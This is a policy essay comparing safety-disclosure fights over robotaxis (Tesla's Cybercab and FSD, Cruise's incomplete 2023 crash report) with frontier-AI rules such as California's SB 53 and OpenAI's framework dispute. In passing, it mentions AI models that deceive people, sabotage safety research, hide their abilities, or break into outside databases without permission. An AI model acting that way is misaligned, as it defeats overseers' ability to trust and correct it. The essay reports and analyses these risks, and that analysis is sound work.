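# What Fights over Self-Driving Car Safety Data Teach about Disclosure Rules for Frontier AI

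## How carmakers and AI developers vouch for their own safety

Companies that run self-driving cars or train powerful AI models know far more than anyone else about how their products fail, and they are also the first to vouch that those products are safe. For about a decade, American carmakers and robotaxi operators have fought with federal and state regulators, newspapers and people hurt in crashes over who can check such claims and what companies must hand over so that others can check them. Governments are now writing rules on the same questions for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

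### The American rules for cars

Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in 1966, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) enforces it. The agency writes the federal safety standards, which cover items such as brake hoses, lamps, tyres, seat belts and window glass. The act requires each standard to be practicable, meet a safety need and use objective terms, so that a carmaker and an inspector who run the same test should get the same result. The first standard dates from February 1967.

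American carmakers certify their own vehicles, without approval from NHTSA. The maker declares that a vehicle meets every standard that applies to it, attaches a label certifying this, and sells it. The law requires "reasonable care" in making the declaration, but no official has to see the evidence first. In Europe, an authority approves each vehicle design before sale, after tests by a designated technical body. NHTSA's *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026) explains to companies entering the business that the United States has no such system, which is called type approval.

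Checking comes later. NHTSA has run a compliance testing programme since 1968 and picks a fresh sample of products each year. It also looks for defects, which are safety faults that can turn up anywhere in a vehicle, including in parts that no standard covers. A defect case usually runs like this:

1. Drivers complain, or the crash and claims data that carmakers have to file begin to show a pattern.
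2. NHTSA staff open an investigation. They may send the company an information request, a formal list of questions that it has a legal duty to answer.
3. If the evidence points to a defect, the company notifies owners and dealers and supplies a remedy, usually free. Most carmakers start the recall before NHTSA orders one.

A carmaker that discovers a defect on its own has the same duty to notify the agency and the owners, and it can face heavy civil penalties if it doesn't.

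The standards fit self-driving cars badly because they "were written for vehicles with human drivers", as NHTSA's chief counsel, Peter Simshauser, put it when the agency announced plans to amend some of them. NHTSA (2026), a March report to Congress, describes work to adapt the rules for lamps, windscreen wipers and defrosters, and the gear-shift interlock to vehicles without manual controls. In June the agency proposed dropping the requirement for a manual brake pedal in driverless vehicles. These amendments remove obstacles to new designs but add no test of how well the software drives.

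No federal standard yet measures how well an automated vehicle drives. In its March report, NHTSA was still researching how to do so, using simulation, augmented-reality tests that put virtual objects in front of a real car, and independent trip recorders. Jonathan Morrison, who heads the agency, said in July that it would begin by asking the public and the industry which "behavioral competencies" an automated vehicle needs and how to test them. He hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The US Department of Transportation promised "the first safety standards for automated vehicle competency" in a September press release, *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*. A client note from the law firm Sidley, *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal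 Crash Avoidance Standards for Autonomous Vehicles*, described such standards as "a longer-term prospect".

A robotaxi company certifies its lamps and seat belts, but it has no federal standard to certify against for how safely the car drives itself. NHTSA can still use its defect powers, but only after a defect exists. Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, recalled thousands of vehicles in 2026 after its cars drove through construction zones at speed. No federal test had required Waymo to show beforehand that its cars could drive safely through construction zones.

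States fill part of the gap, but unevenly. Fung, Kilander and Shannon (2026), in *Building Trust Through Transparency*, a paper for the Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, found that California had the most detailed rules. Companies testing automated vehicles there had to report any collision within ten days, regardless of fault, and report yearly on each time a safety driver took over. Texas had little more than a box on the police crash form, and many states had no rules of their own. California's raw reports are public, but they are complex and unstandardised, so few people outside the industry could learn much from them.

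### Driver assistance and automated driving

People use "self-driving" for two different kinds of product. Driver assistance steers the car and controls its speed while a human supervises and stays responsible. An automated driving system does all the driving within set conditions, with nobody supervising from the driver's seat. SAE International, an engineering body, grades automation from Level 0 to Level 5, and NHTSA counts Levels 3 to 5 as automated driving. At Level 3, the person in the driver's seat need not watch the road but must take over when the system alerts them. Waymo and Zoox robotaxis carry passengers with no human driver, inside defined areas. Tesla's Autopilot, the best-known driver assistance system, needs a driver who is paying attention.

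What a crash report has to contain depends on whether the car was assisting a driver or driving itself. After a crash with driver assistance, the company can point to the human who should have been watching, so the report is worth little unless it records whether the system was on and what the driver was doing. A robotaxi has no such person, and the company is in effect the driver. Safety figures for one kind of product are therefore weak evidence about the other, and totals that mix them can mislead. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, a 2023 essay by a former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, linked "automotive AI" to at least 25 confirmed deaths in the United States. That count does not separate driver assistance from automated driving, and the essay notes that cars with driver assistance are far more numerous.

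Fung and his co-authors want a single federal reporting standard to improve the data, but only for vehicles that need no human operator. That would leave out the larger fleet of vehicles that do.

### From training run to release

A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, starts as a large neural network that can do nothing useful. The developer trains it to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing and computer code, adjusting the network's internal numbers. Laws tend to identify the biggest models by the amount of arithmetic used in training, which Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* likens to the number of times the beads move on an abacus. The EU sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, though the European Commission can also designate smaller models. California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10²⁶.

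The developer then trains the model further on worked examples, human ratings and tasks that a computer can mark, until it answers questions and follows instructions. Many models now also work as agents, taking many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. After training, the developer tests the model for ability and for danger, including whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and whether users can persuade it to do things it normally refuses.

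By this stage the developer's staff are often using the model to write code and run experiments. This can go on for weeks or months, and outsiders may not know the model exists. The developer then releases it to the public through an app, through a paid interface for other companies' software, or as files anyone can download. The developer usually keeps changing the model after release, so test results from launch day may not describe the version in use six months later.

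AI developers make their case for safety in two kinds of document. A safety framework explains publicly how the developer will assess and limit severe risks from all its models. It typically lists the dangers that concern the company, sets the capability levels at which extra safeguards apply, and identifies who in the company makes the decisions. A system card, published around the release of a particular model, describes the tests the developer ran and the safeguards it added.

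AI developers' safety reporting looks like carmakers' self-certification without an outside standard. A carmaker certifies that its lamps meet a standard NHTSA wrote, whereas an AI developer writes its own framework, chooses the tests, runs most of them and publishes the results in a format it designed. A robotaxi company is in much the same position when it publishes evidence about its driving.

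The 2023 essay in IEEE Spectrum argued that AI companies should not police themselves, but it treated the stakes as lower than with cars because a language model could only produce nonsense, while a car could kill. That contrast is weaker now. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, points to models that have found and exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission. The report deals mainly with SB 53, California's law on frontier models. Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law* describes the law's purpose as turning years of voluntary commitments into public duties that a state can enforce. Under SB 53, companies still design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies gain powers to check. The slogan "trust but verify" for this approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier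 AI Policy* (Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, 2025).

Carnegie defends the arrangement on the grounds that the companies hold much of the expertise and that detailed rules written too early could lock in the wrong methods. That seems fair as far as it goes, but it makes the arrangement depend heavily on verification. A year after the law passed, Carnegie was still discussing how detailed a framework should be and how officials should sort the incident reports they receive.

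### Three audiences for safety information

"Disclosure" can mean showing something to the public, to a regulator or to an independent outsider, and arguments about it go wrong when people do not say which.

The public gets system cards, safety frameworks, company safety pages and whatever agencies post online. Anyone can compare these documents, and researchers and reporters sometimes find errors that officials missed. But readers cannot make a company answer questions, and they must rely on the figures that the company or agency chose to release.

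Regulators can often see much more than the public if they keep the material confidential. Companies ask US agencies to withhold what they call confidential business information, arguing that its release would help competitors. Even the crash reports that NHTSA collects under its Standing General Order can be published with the crash description blacked out. Confidential access only helps if officials can understand what they receive, and the former NHTSA adviser thought federal and state transport departments had too few people who could.

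People outside both the company and its regulator can also check safety. An independent investigator establishes what happened in a particular incident, while an outside auditor regularly checks a company's claims or compliance, whether or not anything has gone wrong. What they can find depends on their access and on who appoints and pays them. Few people are qualified for this work, and they move between employers. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California emergency office that receives SB 53 incident reports, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

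Federal testing of AI models shows how information can reach one of these audiences but not the others. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate early versions of their models before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. An executive order followed on 2 June, with a voluntary framework for government review of frontier systems. The administration kept that framework confidential. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated 9 September, advocacy groups urged the president to publish it. Officials could therefore examine an unreleased model under rules that neither the public nor outside auditors could read.

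Some of this secrecy is reasonable. A detailed account of how a model helped with a break-in might help the next intruder, and companies may share less if they expect the press to report what they share. The case for keeping the procedure itself secret seems weaker, although a developer that knew the exact pass mark might train its model to clear it.

To serve several audiences, Fung and his colleagues propose two levels of disclosure for driverless cars. A public dashboard would show incidents per million miles, broken down by road type and conditions, and a more detailed database would be open only to regulators and approved researchers. They argue that publishing everything would push companies to hide trade secrets, while broad exemptions would leave real dangers hidden. How well this works depends on who approves the researchers and whether those researchers may say publicly when the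 dashboard and the database don't match.

### The AI rules in play

Washington has been less keen than the states. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a federal government that has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI, even as state bills converge on published safety frameworks. Of the White House's own terms for the industry, Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, wrote that they included "police yourselves". The main instruments are these:

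- California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, to report critical safety incidents to the state and to protect whistleblowers.
- New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's S.B. 315 take a similar approach, with safety frameworks that developers must adopt and publish.
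- The EU AI Act obliges developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks and to report serious incidents to the European Commission.
- The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, explain is about AI in general despite its name, is a set of voluntary commitments that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026, and its signatories have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported.

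## Tesla's confidential answers on the Cybercab and Full Self-Driving

Tesla fought over safety evidence under two opposite legal systems in 2026. In the United States, Tesla itself certified the Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals, while in Europe it needed official approval for Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver assistance system. Regulators in both places hold safety documents on these products that the public cannot read.

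### Twenty-one questions about a car with no brake pedal

Tesla began commercial Cybercab rides in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026, after telling NHTSA that it had certified the cars as meeting every applicable federal standard. NHTSA opened an investigation the same day, though no crash had prompted it. NHTSA staff estimated in the one-page opening document, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), that the investigation covered about 1,000 vehicles, and noted that the cars lack "permanently attached, conventional manual controls". The agency wanted to see the process and technical data behind the certification, and to learn how far Tesla had relied on its own judgement that some standards do not apply to a car without a driver.

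Tesla says the Cybercab already complies with safety standards and so needs no exemption, which is official permission to depart from a standard. An exemption would limit how many cars Tesla could build, and Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) links the company's position to chief executive Elon Musk's plan to make Cybercabs by the millions. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*, expects Tesla to argue that rules written for human drivers were never meant for a car that does all the driving itself. That argument is somewhat convincing for rules such as the one on turn signals that cancel when the steering wheel turns back, but less so for the brake standard, which names the control that the Cybercab lacks.

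On 10 September NHTSA sent Tesla a Special Order, an information request that the company had to answer under oath by 30 September. According to Carscoops' *NHTSA Wants Tesla To Explain What Made Cybercab Street Legal* (2026), the 21 questions included these:

- Can a person drive the car with controls attached temporarily, and did Tesla rely on such controls to certify it? If so, how does removing them square with the federal ban on disabling required safety equipment?
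- Which standards did Tesla decide did not apply, and what is the full justification for each decision?
- How does the car satisfy the rule that "The service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control"?
- What information does Tesla have that the car fails a standard, including results from tests it considers invalid?

The request for tests that Tesla considers invalid matters because a company making its own case would naturally leave them out. NHTSA has not shown that Tesla used temporary controls to pass any test, but it asked about this, and a responsible officer at Tesla had to swear that the answers were complete and accurate.

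### What backs an information request

Tesla faces penalties of up to $139 million if it does not answer NHTSA fully, accurately and on time. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a July letter to Tesla in a separate investigation of FSD, lists a maximum penalty of $27,874 a day for each violation and a cap of $139,356,994 for a related series of violations. At that rate, a single unanswered question would take almost 14 years to reach the cap, while 21 unanswered questions would reach it in about eight months if NHTSA counted each one separately. The agency can also seek a court order.

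Those sums may not deter a company that hopes to sell millions of cars. The sworn affidavit may matter more, since it puts an individual's name to the answers. Tesla must also defend the certificate itself. Federal law forbids certifying a vehicle if reasonable care would show that the certificate is false or misleading in an important respect, and NHTSA quoted that provision in the order.

The July letter shows how far an information request can reach. It concerns nine crashes in which fog, glare or airborne dust may have impaired FSD without the driver realising it. NHTSA made 24 numbered requests and wanted drafts and internal messages as well as finished reports. They covered:

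- monthly mileage in each driving mode, which investigators need to turn a count of crashes into a rate
- everything connected with an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA thought relevant to the limits of a system that relies on cameras alone
- the reasons for a 2024 update that changed a warning about degraded vision from red to yellow and removed its chime
- fifteen public statements about FSD by Tesla and Musk, with a question about whether each implies more ability than the system has

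NHTSA posts such letters on its website, so anyone can learn that Tesla has a document called "Radar Saves Us", even if they can't read the document itself.

Companies can usually get more time. On 5 August, a week before the deadline, Tesla asked for a partial extension on the FSD letter, and NHTSA staff agreed the next day (NHTSA, *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). Tesla also asked for eight more weeks to answer the Cybercab questions, and the agency gave it 30 days, until 30 October.

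### One sentence for the public

Tesla answered the Cybercab questions, but Rivers (2026), in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*, reported on 6 November that the public version of the company's response contained only one sentence: "The entirety of this file is confidential business information."

Under the procedure in the July letter, a company seeking confidential treatment uploads a complete version of each file for the agency and a redacted one for the public. It also sends NHTSA's chief counsel a signed certificate and a letter giving its reasons. It can mark whole pages as confidential or put brackets round particular passages. The company initially chooses what to redact, and nothing in the July letter stops it from claiming every page, although its claim is formally a request.

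NHTSA is stricter about documents that a company keeps from the agency itself. If Tesla withholds something as legally privileged, it must supply a log giving each item's date, subject, sender and recipients and explaining why the privilege applies. The letter does not require a similar public list of material that Tesla gives the agency but keeps from the public. Readers of the Cybercab file therefore cannot tell which of the 21 answers contain engineering data and which legal argument.

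Some of the answers probably contain trade secrets, since test results on a new braking system could help a competitor. But Tesla's explanation of how a car with no pedal satisfies a foot-brake rule is an interpretation of a public regulation. Tesla could reply that this interpretation has commercial value too, because a rival might copy it and avoid the limit on exempted vehicles. That seems to be a reason to publish it, since a federal rule ought to mean the same thing for every carmaker.

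Tesla had kept its answers private before. In August 2025 NHTSA disclosed that Tesla had answered its questions about the Austin robotaxi service in meetings and that there was no public version of the answers, according to Bloomberg Law's *NHTSA Staff Sought Ride in Tesla Robotaxis in Austin Last Month* (2025). Tesla has also claimed confidentiality over parts of its crash reports.

Tesla went ahead with its plans to sell the Cybercab while NHTSA's questions were still open. Claims Journal's *Tesla Aiming Sell Cybercab Robotaxis by End of Year Despite Federal Probe* (2026) reported that Lars Moravy, Tesla's engineering chief, said on 21 October that the company aimed to start selling the car to the public by the end of the year. Two days later, EconoTimes' *U.S. Safety Agency Sets Oct. 30 Deadline for Tesla Cybercab Answers* (2026) noted that NHTSA had announced no finding of a violation.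 The first buyers could therefore own a Cybercab without being able to read the legal basis for it.

### Zoox took the exemption route

Zoox, a robotaxi company that Amazon owns, once argued, as Tesla does, that it needed no exemption. In 2022 it certified its own carriage-style vehicle, which also lacks manual controls. NHTSA investigated, and after a dispute of about two years Zoox said it would apply for an exemption. The agency simplified the application process in 2025 and approved Zoox in July 2026, which allowed the company to start charging passengers. By law, the exemption covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year.

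Ann Carlson, a former acting head of NHTSA, said the Zoox case had made clear that the agency expects developers of driverless vehicles to apply for exemptions. She called Tesla's decision to ignore that "gobsmacking". Techdirt's *Musk's Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, quoted her remarks from Ars Technica. Before the investigation opened, Moravy told investors that Tesla had a "great relationship" with Jonathan Morrison, NHTSA's administrator, and had been open with the agency about the Cybercab for years.

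The two accounts can both be true. NHTSA wants driverless cars on the road and is rewriting the standards that block them, so Tesla may be betting that the brake-pedal rule will be removed before anyone enforces it. NHTSA says publicly that it expects every company to obey the existing standards until it finishes rewriting them.

The exemption route is better for disclosure because the company has to admit that its vehicle departs from a standard, and the agency has to decide whether to allow it. Tesla's route puts much the same question into a confidential file. If NHTSA accepts Tesla's confidential answer, Zoox will have a production cap because it was candid, and the next company will have good reason to copy Tesla.

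### Dutch approval of Full Self-Driving

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD in April 2026 and has since argued for its adoption across the European Union. According to the Reuters article *Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators Keep 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data Secret* (Kirkham and Mannes, 2026), RDW would not tell the public how it had evaluated the system or why it had judged it safe.

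Emails between Tesla and RDW, which Reuters obtained through a public-records request, show that Tesla had pressed the regulator since late 2024 to keep the safety review documents secret, arguing that publication could expose trade secrets. In April 2025 Tesla asked the regulator to confirm that it would "never" publish any of them, according to 凤凰网's *特斯拉施压，欧洲监管机构对FSD安全测评数据保密* (2026), a Chinese account of the Reuters reporting. RDW also cites Tesla's commercial secrets, but insists that it decided to withhold the material on its own judgement, not because Tesla asked.

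It is hard to know whether Tesla's pressure changed the outcome, since RDW might have refused anyway. Six other European regulators, among them those of Germany, Denmark and Norway, have also declined to publish FSD test data, including material that RDW sent them. One authority's secrecy can therefore extend to every country that receives its evidence.

The quality of RDW's own testing matters a great deal because the figures Tesla supplied were poor. Stan (2026) reported in June, in *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data*, that Tesla gave regulators in Sweden and the Netherlands safety statistics that researchers consider misleading. Tesla compared the rate of FSD crashes severe enough to set off an airbag with a federal crash rate that included minor collisions, which would make almost any car look safe. It also compared its own vehicles with an American fleet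 whose average age is over 12 years, without allowing for newer cars being safer.

RDW said it had not relied on those figures and had done "extensive testing" of its own, on closed tracks and public roads and in various conditions, but it did not specify how it measured performance or safety. The approval may be sound if the testing was thorough, but outsiders cannot tell whether it was, and further emails give them some reason to question it. *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026), published as an EU vote on the system approached, reports that Tesla pushed RDW to scale back its review and objected to a bill of €365,000.

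Oliver Carsten, a professor of transport safety at the University of Leeds, thinks RDW should publish its test procedures and analysis in the public interest. Frank Mutze of the European Transport Safety Council said that unless it does, people can only trust that RDW did the necessary work.

### Evidence for the authority, not for the public

RDW examined FSD before ordinary drivers in Europe could use it, but NHTSA did not start asking how Tesla had certified the Cybercab until the day rides began in Austin. Prior approval is safer if the authority is competent and can resist pressure.

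Americans can see NHTSA's questions but none of Tesla's answers. Europeans can see emails about the approval review, because reporters asked for them, but not the review itself. Both self-certification and prior approval put evidence before an authority without making it public.

Confidentiality is easier to justify for a company's raw evidence than for the regulator's conclusions. A company may give a regulator fuller answers if they will stay private, and the regulator, unlike a newspaper reader, has the staff and legal powers to act on them. But secrecy does the most damage when it also hides the reasons for a decision that affects everyone on the road. RDW could publish the conditions it tested, the result it required and the result FSD achieved, and competitors would learn little about Tesla's software. NHTSA could likewise publish the list of standards that Tesla considers inapplicable.

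### OpenAI's framework and GPT-5.3-Codex

Frontier developers in California have to publish more about their reasoning than Tesla did. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest of them to follow their published safety frameworks and prohibits misleading statements about compliance. The frameworks must cover catastrophic risks, defined as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage.

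Within weeks, the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking these duties. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework, the company's published safety framework. In effect, OpenAI was treating the model as capable enough at coding to help someone cause significant harm.

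The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the special safeguards that OpenAI's framework calls for on models with high cyber risk. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI disputes the allegation (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

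OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said that the extra safeguards apply only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently over extended periods. It conceded that the framework was "ambiguous" on this and said it had tried to clarify it in the model's system card. GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy in its tests, and internal experts, including the company's Safety Advisory Group, agreed.

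The dispute is partly about wording. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, read the documents and saw no ambiguity. The Midas Project argued that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. That is the better criticism because it holds under either reading. OpenAI decided what its own rule meant in the same document where it said the model complied.

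The dispute also depends on whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure this and relied on proxy tests. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. This casts some doubt on OpenAI's judgement but doesn't disprove it, since a model can lead a benchmark and still fall short of the level of autonomy the framework refers to.

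California's Attorney General could seek millions of dollars in penalties if an investigation proved the allegations. The office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. In February, the public had two interpretations of the framework, and no official had ruled on either.

OpenAI and Tesla both argued that a safeguard written for a different kind of product does not cover theirs. OpenAI made its argument in public, so the Midas Project and Calvin could compare its framework with the system card line by line. Nobody outside NHTSA can make a similar comparison for the Cybercab. SB 53 gives OpenAI and its competitors the same duty to publish.

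### Who writes the standard

The comparison between SB 53 and vehicle certification has a serious weakness:

1. A declaration of compliance tells outsiders something only if the company making it cannot decide what the standard means or alter it to suit the product.
2. NHTSA wrote the brake standard, and Tesla cannot amend it. OpenAI wrote the Preparedness Framework, interprets it and can revise it.
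3. So a frontier developer's declaration tells outsiders less than a carmaker's, even when both companies are honest.

NHTSA needed only a twelve-word rule about a foot control to put Tesla on the defensive. California would first have to establish what OpenAI had promised, and OpenAI is the leading authority on what it meant. The arrangement also discourages developers from writing exact thresholds into their frameworks, because exact thresholds make a breach easy to spot and loose wording leaves room to explain. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, complained that SB 53 asks companies to do little more than "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

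The contrast is weaker for the driving itself, because no federal standard yet covers how well a robotaxi drives. SB 53 also has one rule that developers can't rewrite, a ban on misleading statements. That ban might cover a company that reinterpreted its framework in bad faith, but it would do little about one that sincerely believed an interpretation that happened to suit it.

Defenders of SB 53 can object that California had no outside standard to impose. OpenAI's admission that it cannot directly measure long-range autonomy supports them, because a state agency that set a pass mark for it would also be guessing. Standards can also become outdated, and one written for cars with drivers now obstructs driverless cars such as the Cybercab. NHTSA has had to begin eight rulemakings in the past year to update its standards, and AI models change faster than cars do.

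California has since decided not to wait for the science to settle. In September 2026, amid alarm over incidents involving AI models, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans. His order revived parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He also convened a group of experts to recommend changes to state law and told agencies to speed up work on two newly signed acts. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors.

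The state published its recommendations on 18 November, but they are not yet law. The administration proposed in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) that the state, rather than companies, should set baseline standards for all AI developers. Companies would undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment, and would need verified protocols for shutting a model down. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and could cap the use of AI to design its successors.

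These proposals only partly answer the objection. They settle who should write the standard, but the announcement doesn't say what test result would be acceptable. The state would have the same trouble measuring long-range autonomy as OpenAI. A shutdown protocol is easier to test, because an inspector can ask for a model on the developer's servers to be stopped and time how long it takes, which is much closer to a brake test. The lack of settled science therefore justifies holding back on capability thresholds, but it gives little reason to hold back on shutdown rules and none to let a developer wait until the day of release to explain its own rule.

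Zoox's exemption suggests one way to handle a state standard that fits a new model badly. The developer could say openly which requirement the model does not meet and ask permission to release it on a limited scale. This would keep the standard from freezing development, but it would work only if applying were easier for a developer than quietly deciding that the rule did not apply.

These cases support a rule that an AI developer must publish any decision that a published safeguard does not apply to a model, along with its reasons, before releasing the model. The developer could withhold only passages that would expose a trade secret or help an attacker. The rule depends on an official outside the company who can reject both the developer's reading of the safeguard and its claims to secrecy.

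## Cruise's crash report that left out the dragging

Tesla's answers to NHTSA are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether they are complete. Cruise, a San Francisco robotaxi company that General Motors (GM) mostly owned, sent NHTSA a crash report in 2023 that described the collision accurately but left out that the car then dragged the pedestrian. Prosecutors, NHTSA, California regulators and a law firm that Cruise hired have published accounts of the case, and the law firm's account includes many of the staff's internal messages.

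### The crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing against the signal in downtown San Francisco, then fled. The impact threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car, which braked, ran over her and stopped. The Cruise car then started moving again to pull over, with the woman trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet.

Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired, traced this second movement to the software. Just before the impact, the car's laser sensors could detect only the woman's raised leg, and the software misclassified the crash as a side collision. The car therefore tried to get out of traffic instead of making the emergency stop it would have made after a frontal collision. It reached 7.7 mph before a mismatch in its wheel speeds made it stop.

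Exponent thought a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too, but an attentive one would have noticed an impact and checked before driving on. The dragging was therefore the part of the crash that regulators most needed to know about.

### What Cruise told regulators the next day

Early news stories blamed Cruise for the whole crash without mentioning the Nissan, and Cruise's executives spent the night trying to correct them. The first video clips from the car ended before the dragging, and the staff who wrote the first press statement did not know about it. At 3:45 a.m. an engineering director told colleagues in a chat channel that the car had driven on after stopping. The full 45-second video reached the same channel at 6:28 a.m.

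The rest of the day went as follows, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose report Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities commission, and the timeline in notes on that report by Luu:

- At 6:45 a.m. senior leaders discussed the dragging and decided not to change the press statement. Staff continued to tell reporters that the car had stopped immediately after the impact.
- At 9:05 a.m. staff prepared for a call with NHTSA. A deputy general counsel called the second movement the "Biggest issue candidly".
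- At 10:30 a.m. the engineering director tried to play the full video to NHTSA from his home computer, but the connection kept failing. Two people recalled that he also paused it after the impact to take questions and never restarted it. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging.
- At 11:30 a.m. Cruise met California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Most of the Cruise staff present remembered playing the full video, while the DMV said the footage it saw ended at the first stop. Cruise's forensic check of the computer could not settle the matter.
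- At 1:40 p.m. Cruise sent NHTSA a copy of the full video.
- At 2:37 p.m. Cruise filed the written report that NHTSA requires within a day of such a crash. It did not mention the dragging.
- At 3:30 p.m. the video played properly for San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials, who asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath. Cruise said yes.

NHTSA's Standing General Order requires "a written description of the pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". Some Cruise employees said they had thought this covered only the collision. Cruise's lawyers also drafted an explanation saying that the report was meant only to notify NHTSA of a crash and that the company had already shown the agency the full video in that morning's meeting.

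That reading is hard to accept because the form asks for post-crash details. A paralegal who did not know about the dragging wrote the report, but the deputy general counsel, who had identified the second movement as the biggest issue that morning, approved it. Reviewers also changed "launching the pedestrian" to "deflecting".

### A month until the corrected report

On 6 October, *Forbes* published a local politician's claim that the car had dragged the woman 20 feet. Cruise had chosen not to answer the magazine's questions.

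NHTSA's *Consent Order*, a 2024 settlement with Cruise, records that the company filed its second report on 11 October. The same paralegal had asked colleagues for updates, "In particular, any status on the ped". One of them replied that there was no news, meaning about the woman's medical condition, but the paralegal understood this to mean that there was no news at all. The report stated that there were "no updates related to this incident" and repeated the first account. It contained less information about the crash than *Forbes* had published.

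NHTSA staff had watched the video by then. On 13 October they told Cruise they were concerned that the car had not stayed stopped, and they opened an investigation three days later. The DMV received the full video on 13 October, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses passenger services, received it on 19 October. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars on 24 October. That day Cruise wrote on its blog that it had "proactively shared information" with all three agencies.

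The corrected report reached NHTSA on 3 November, a month after the first. GM had urged Cruise to include the car's second movement, and Cruise's chief legal officer agreed. Another company lawyer had argued that this was unnecessary because an upcoming recall notice would cover it.

### Penalties and commercial losses

| Authority | Penalty | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| California DMV, October 2023 | Suspension of driverless permits | Took effect at once and lasted until Cruise met the DMV's conditions. Cruise could still test with human safety drivers. |
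| CPUC, June 2024 | $112,500 | $7,500 for each of 15 days without full information. Cruise also had to send collision reports to the CPUC and NHTSA. |
| NHTSA, September 2024 | $1.5 million | Two years of supervision, which NHTSA could extend by a year, with a plan to fix crash reporting, regular safety reports and quarterly meetings. |
| Justice Department, November 2024 | $500,000 criminal fine | Three-year deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors hold back the charge while Cruise complies. Cruise had to cooperate with investigators, run a safety compliance programme and report on it every year. |

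The three fines come to just over $2.1 million. SFist (2024) put Cruise's settlement with the injured woman at $8 million, almost four times as much. Cruise also stopped driverless operations nationwide, recalled the driving systems in 950 vehicles, shelved its expansion plans and cut 24% of its staff, and much of its senior leadership left. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, though the crash was not its only reason.

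The permit suspension probably hurt Cruise far more than the fines did. It came three weeks after the crash, while the fines came eight to thirteen months after. The DMV suspended the permit both because of Cruise's reporting and because it judged the cars unsafe, so it is hard to say how much harm Cruise would have avoided by being candid.

The CPUC fined Cruise the maximum under only one of the laws it could have used. CPUC's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling Ordering Cruise LLC* (2023) also cited a law that allows up to $100,000 per offence. Claims Journal (2024) reported that Cruise first offered $75,000, then raised its offer after a judge asked why the figure should not be at least $112,500.

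NHTSA's settlement with Cruise gave the agency information that would have been useful before the crash. Every 90 days, Cruise had to report the miles its cars had driven in each postal code, important software changes, known traffic violations, and the safety metrics it would use to decide whether to expand or shrink its service.

### Motive and the commissioned review

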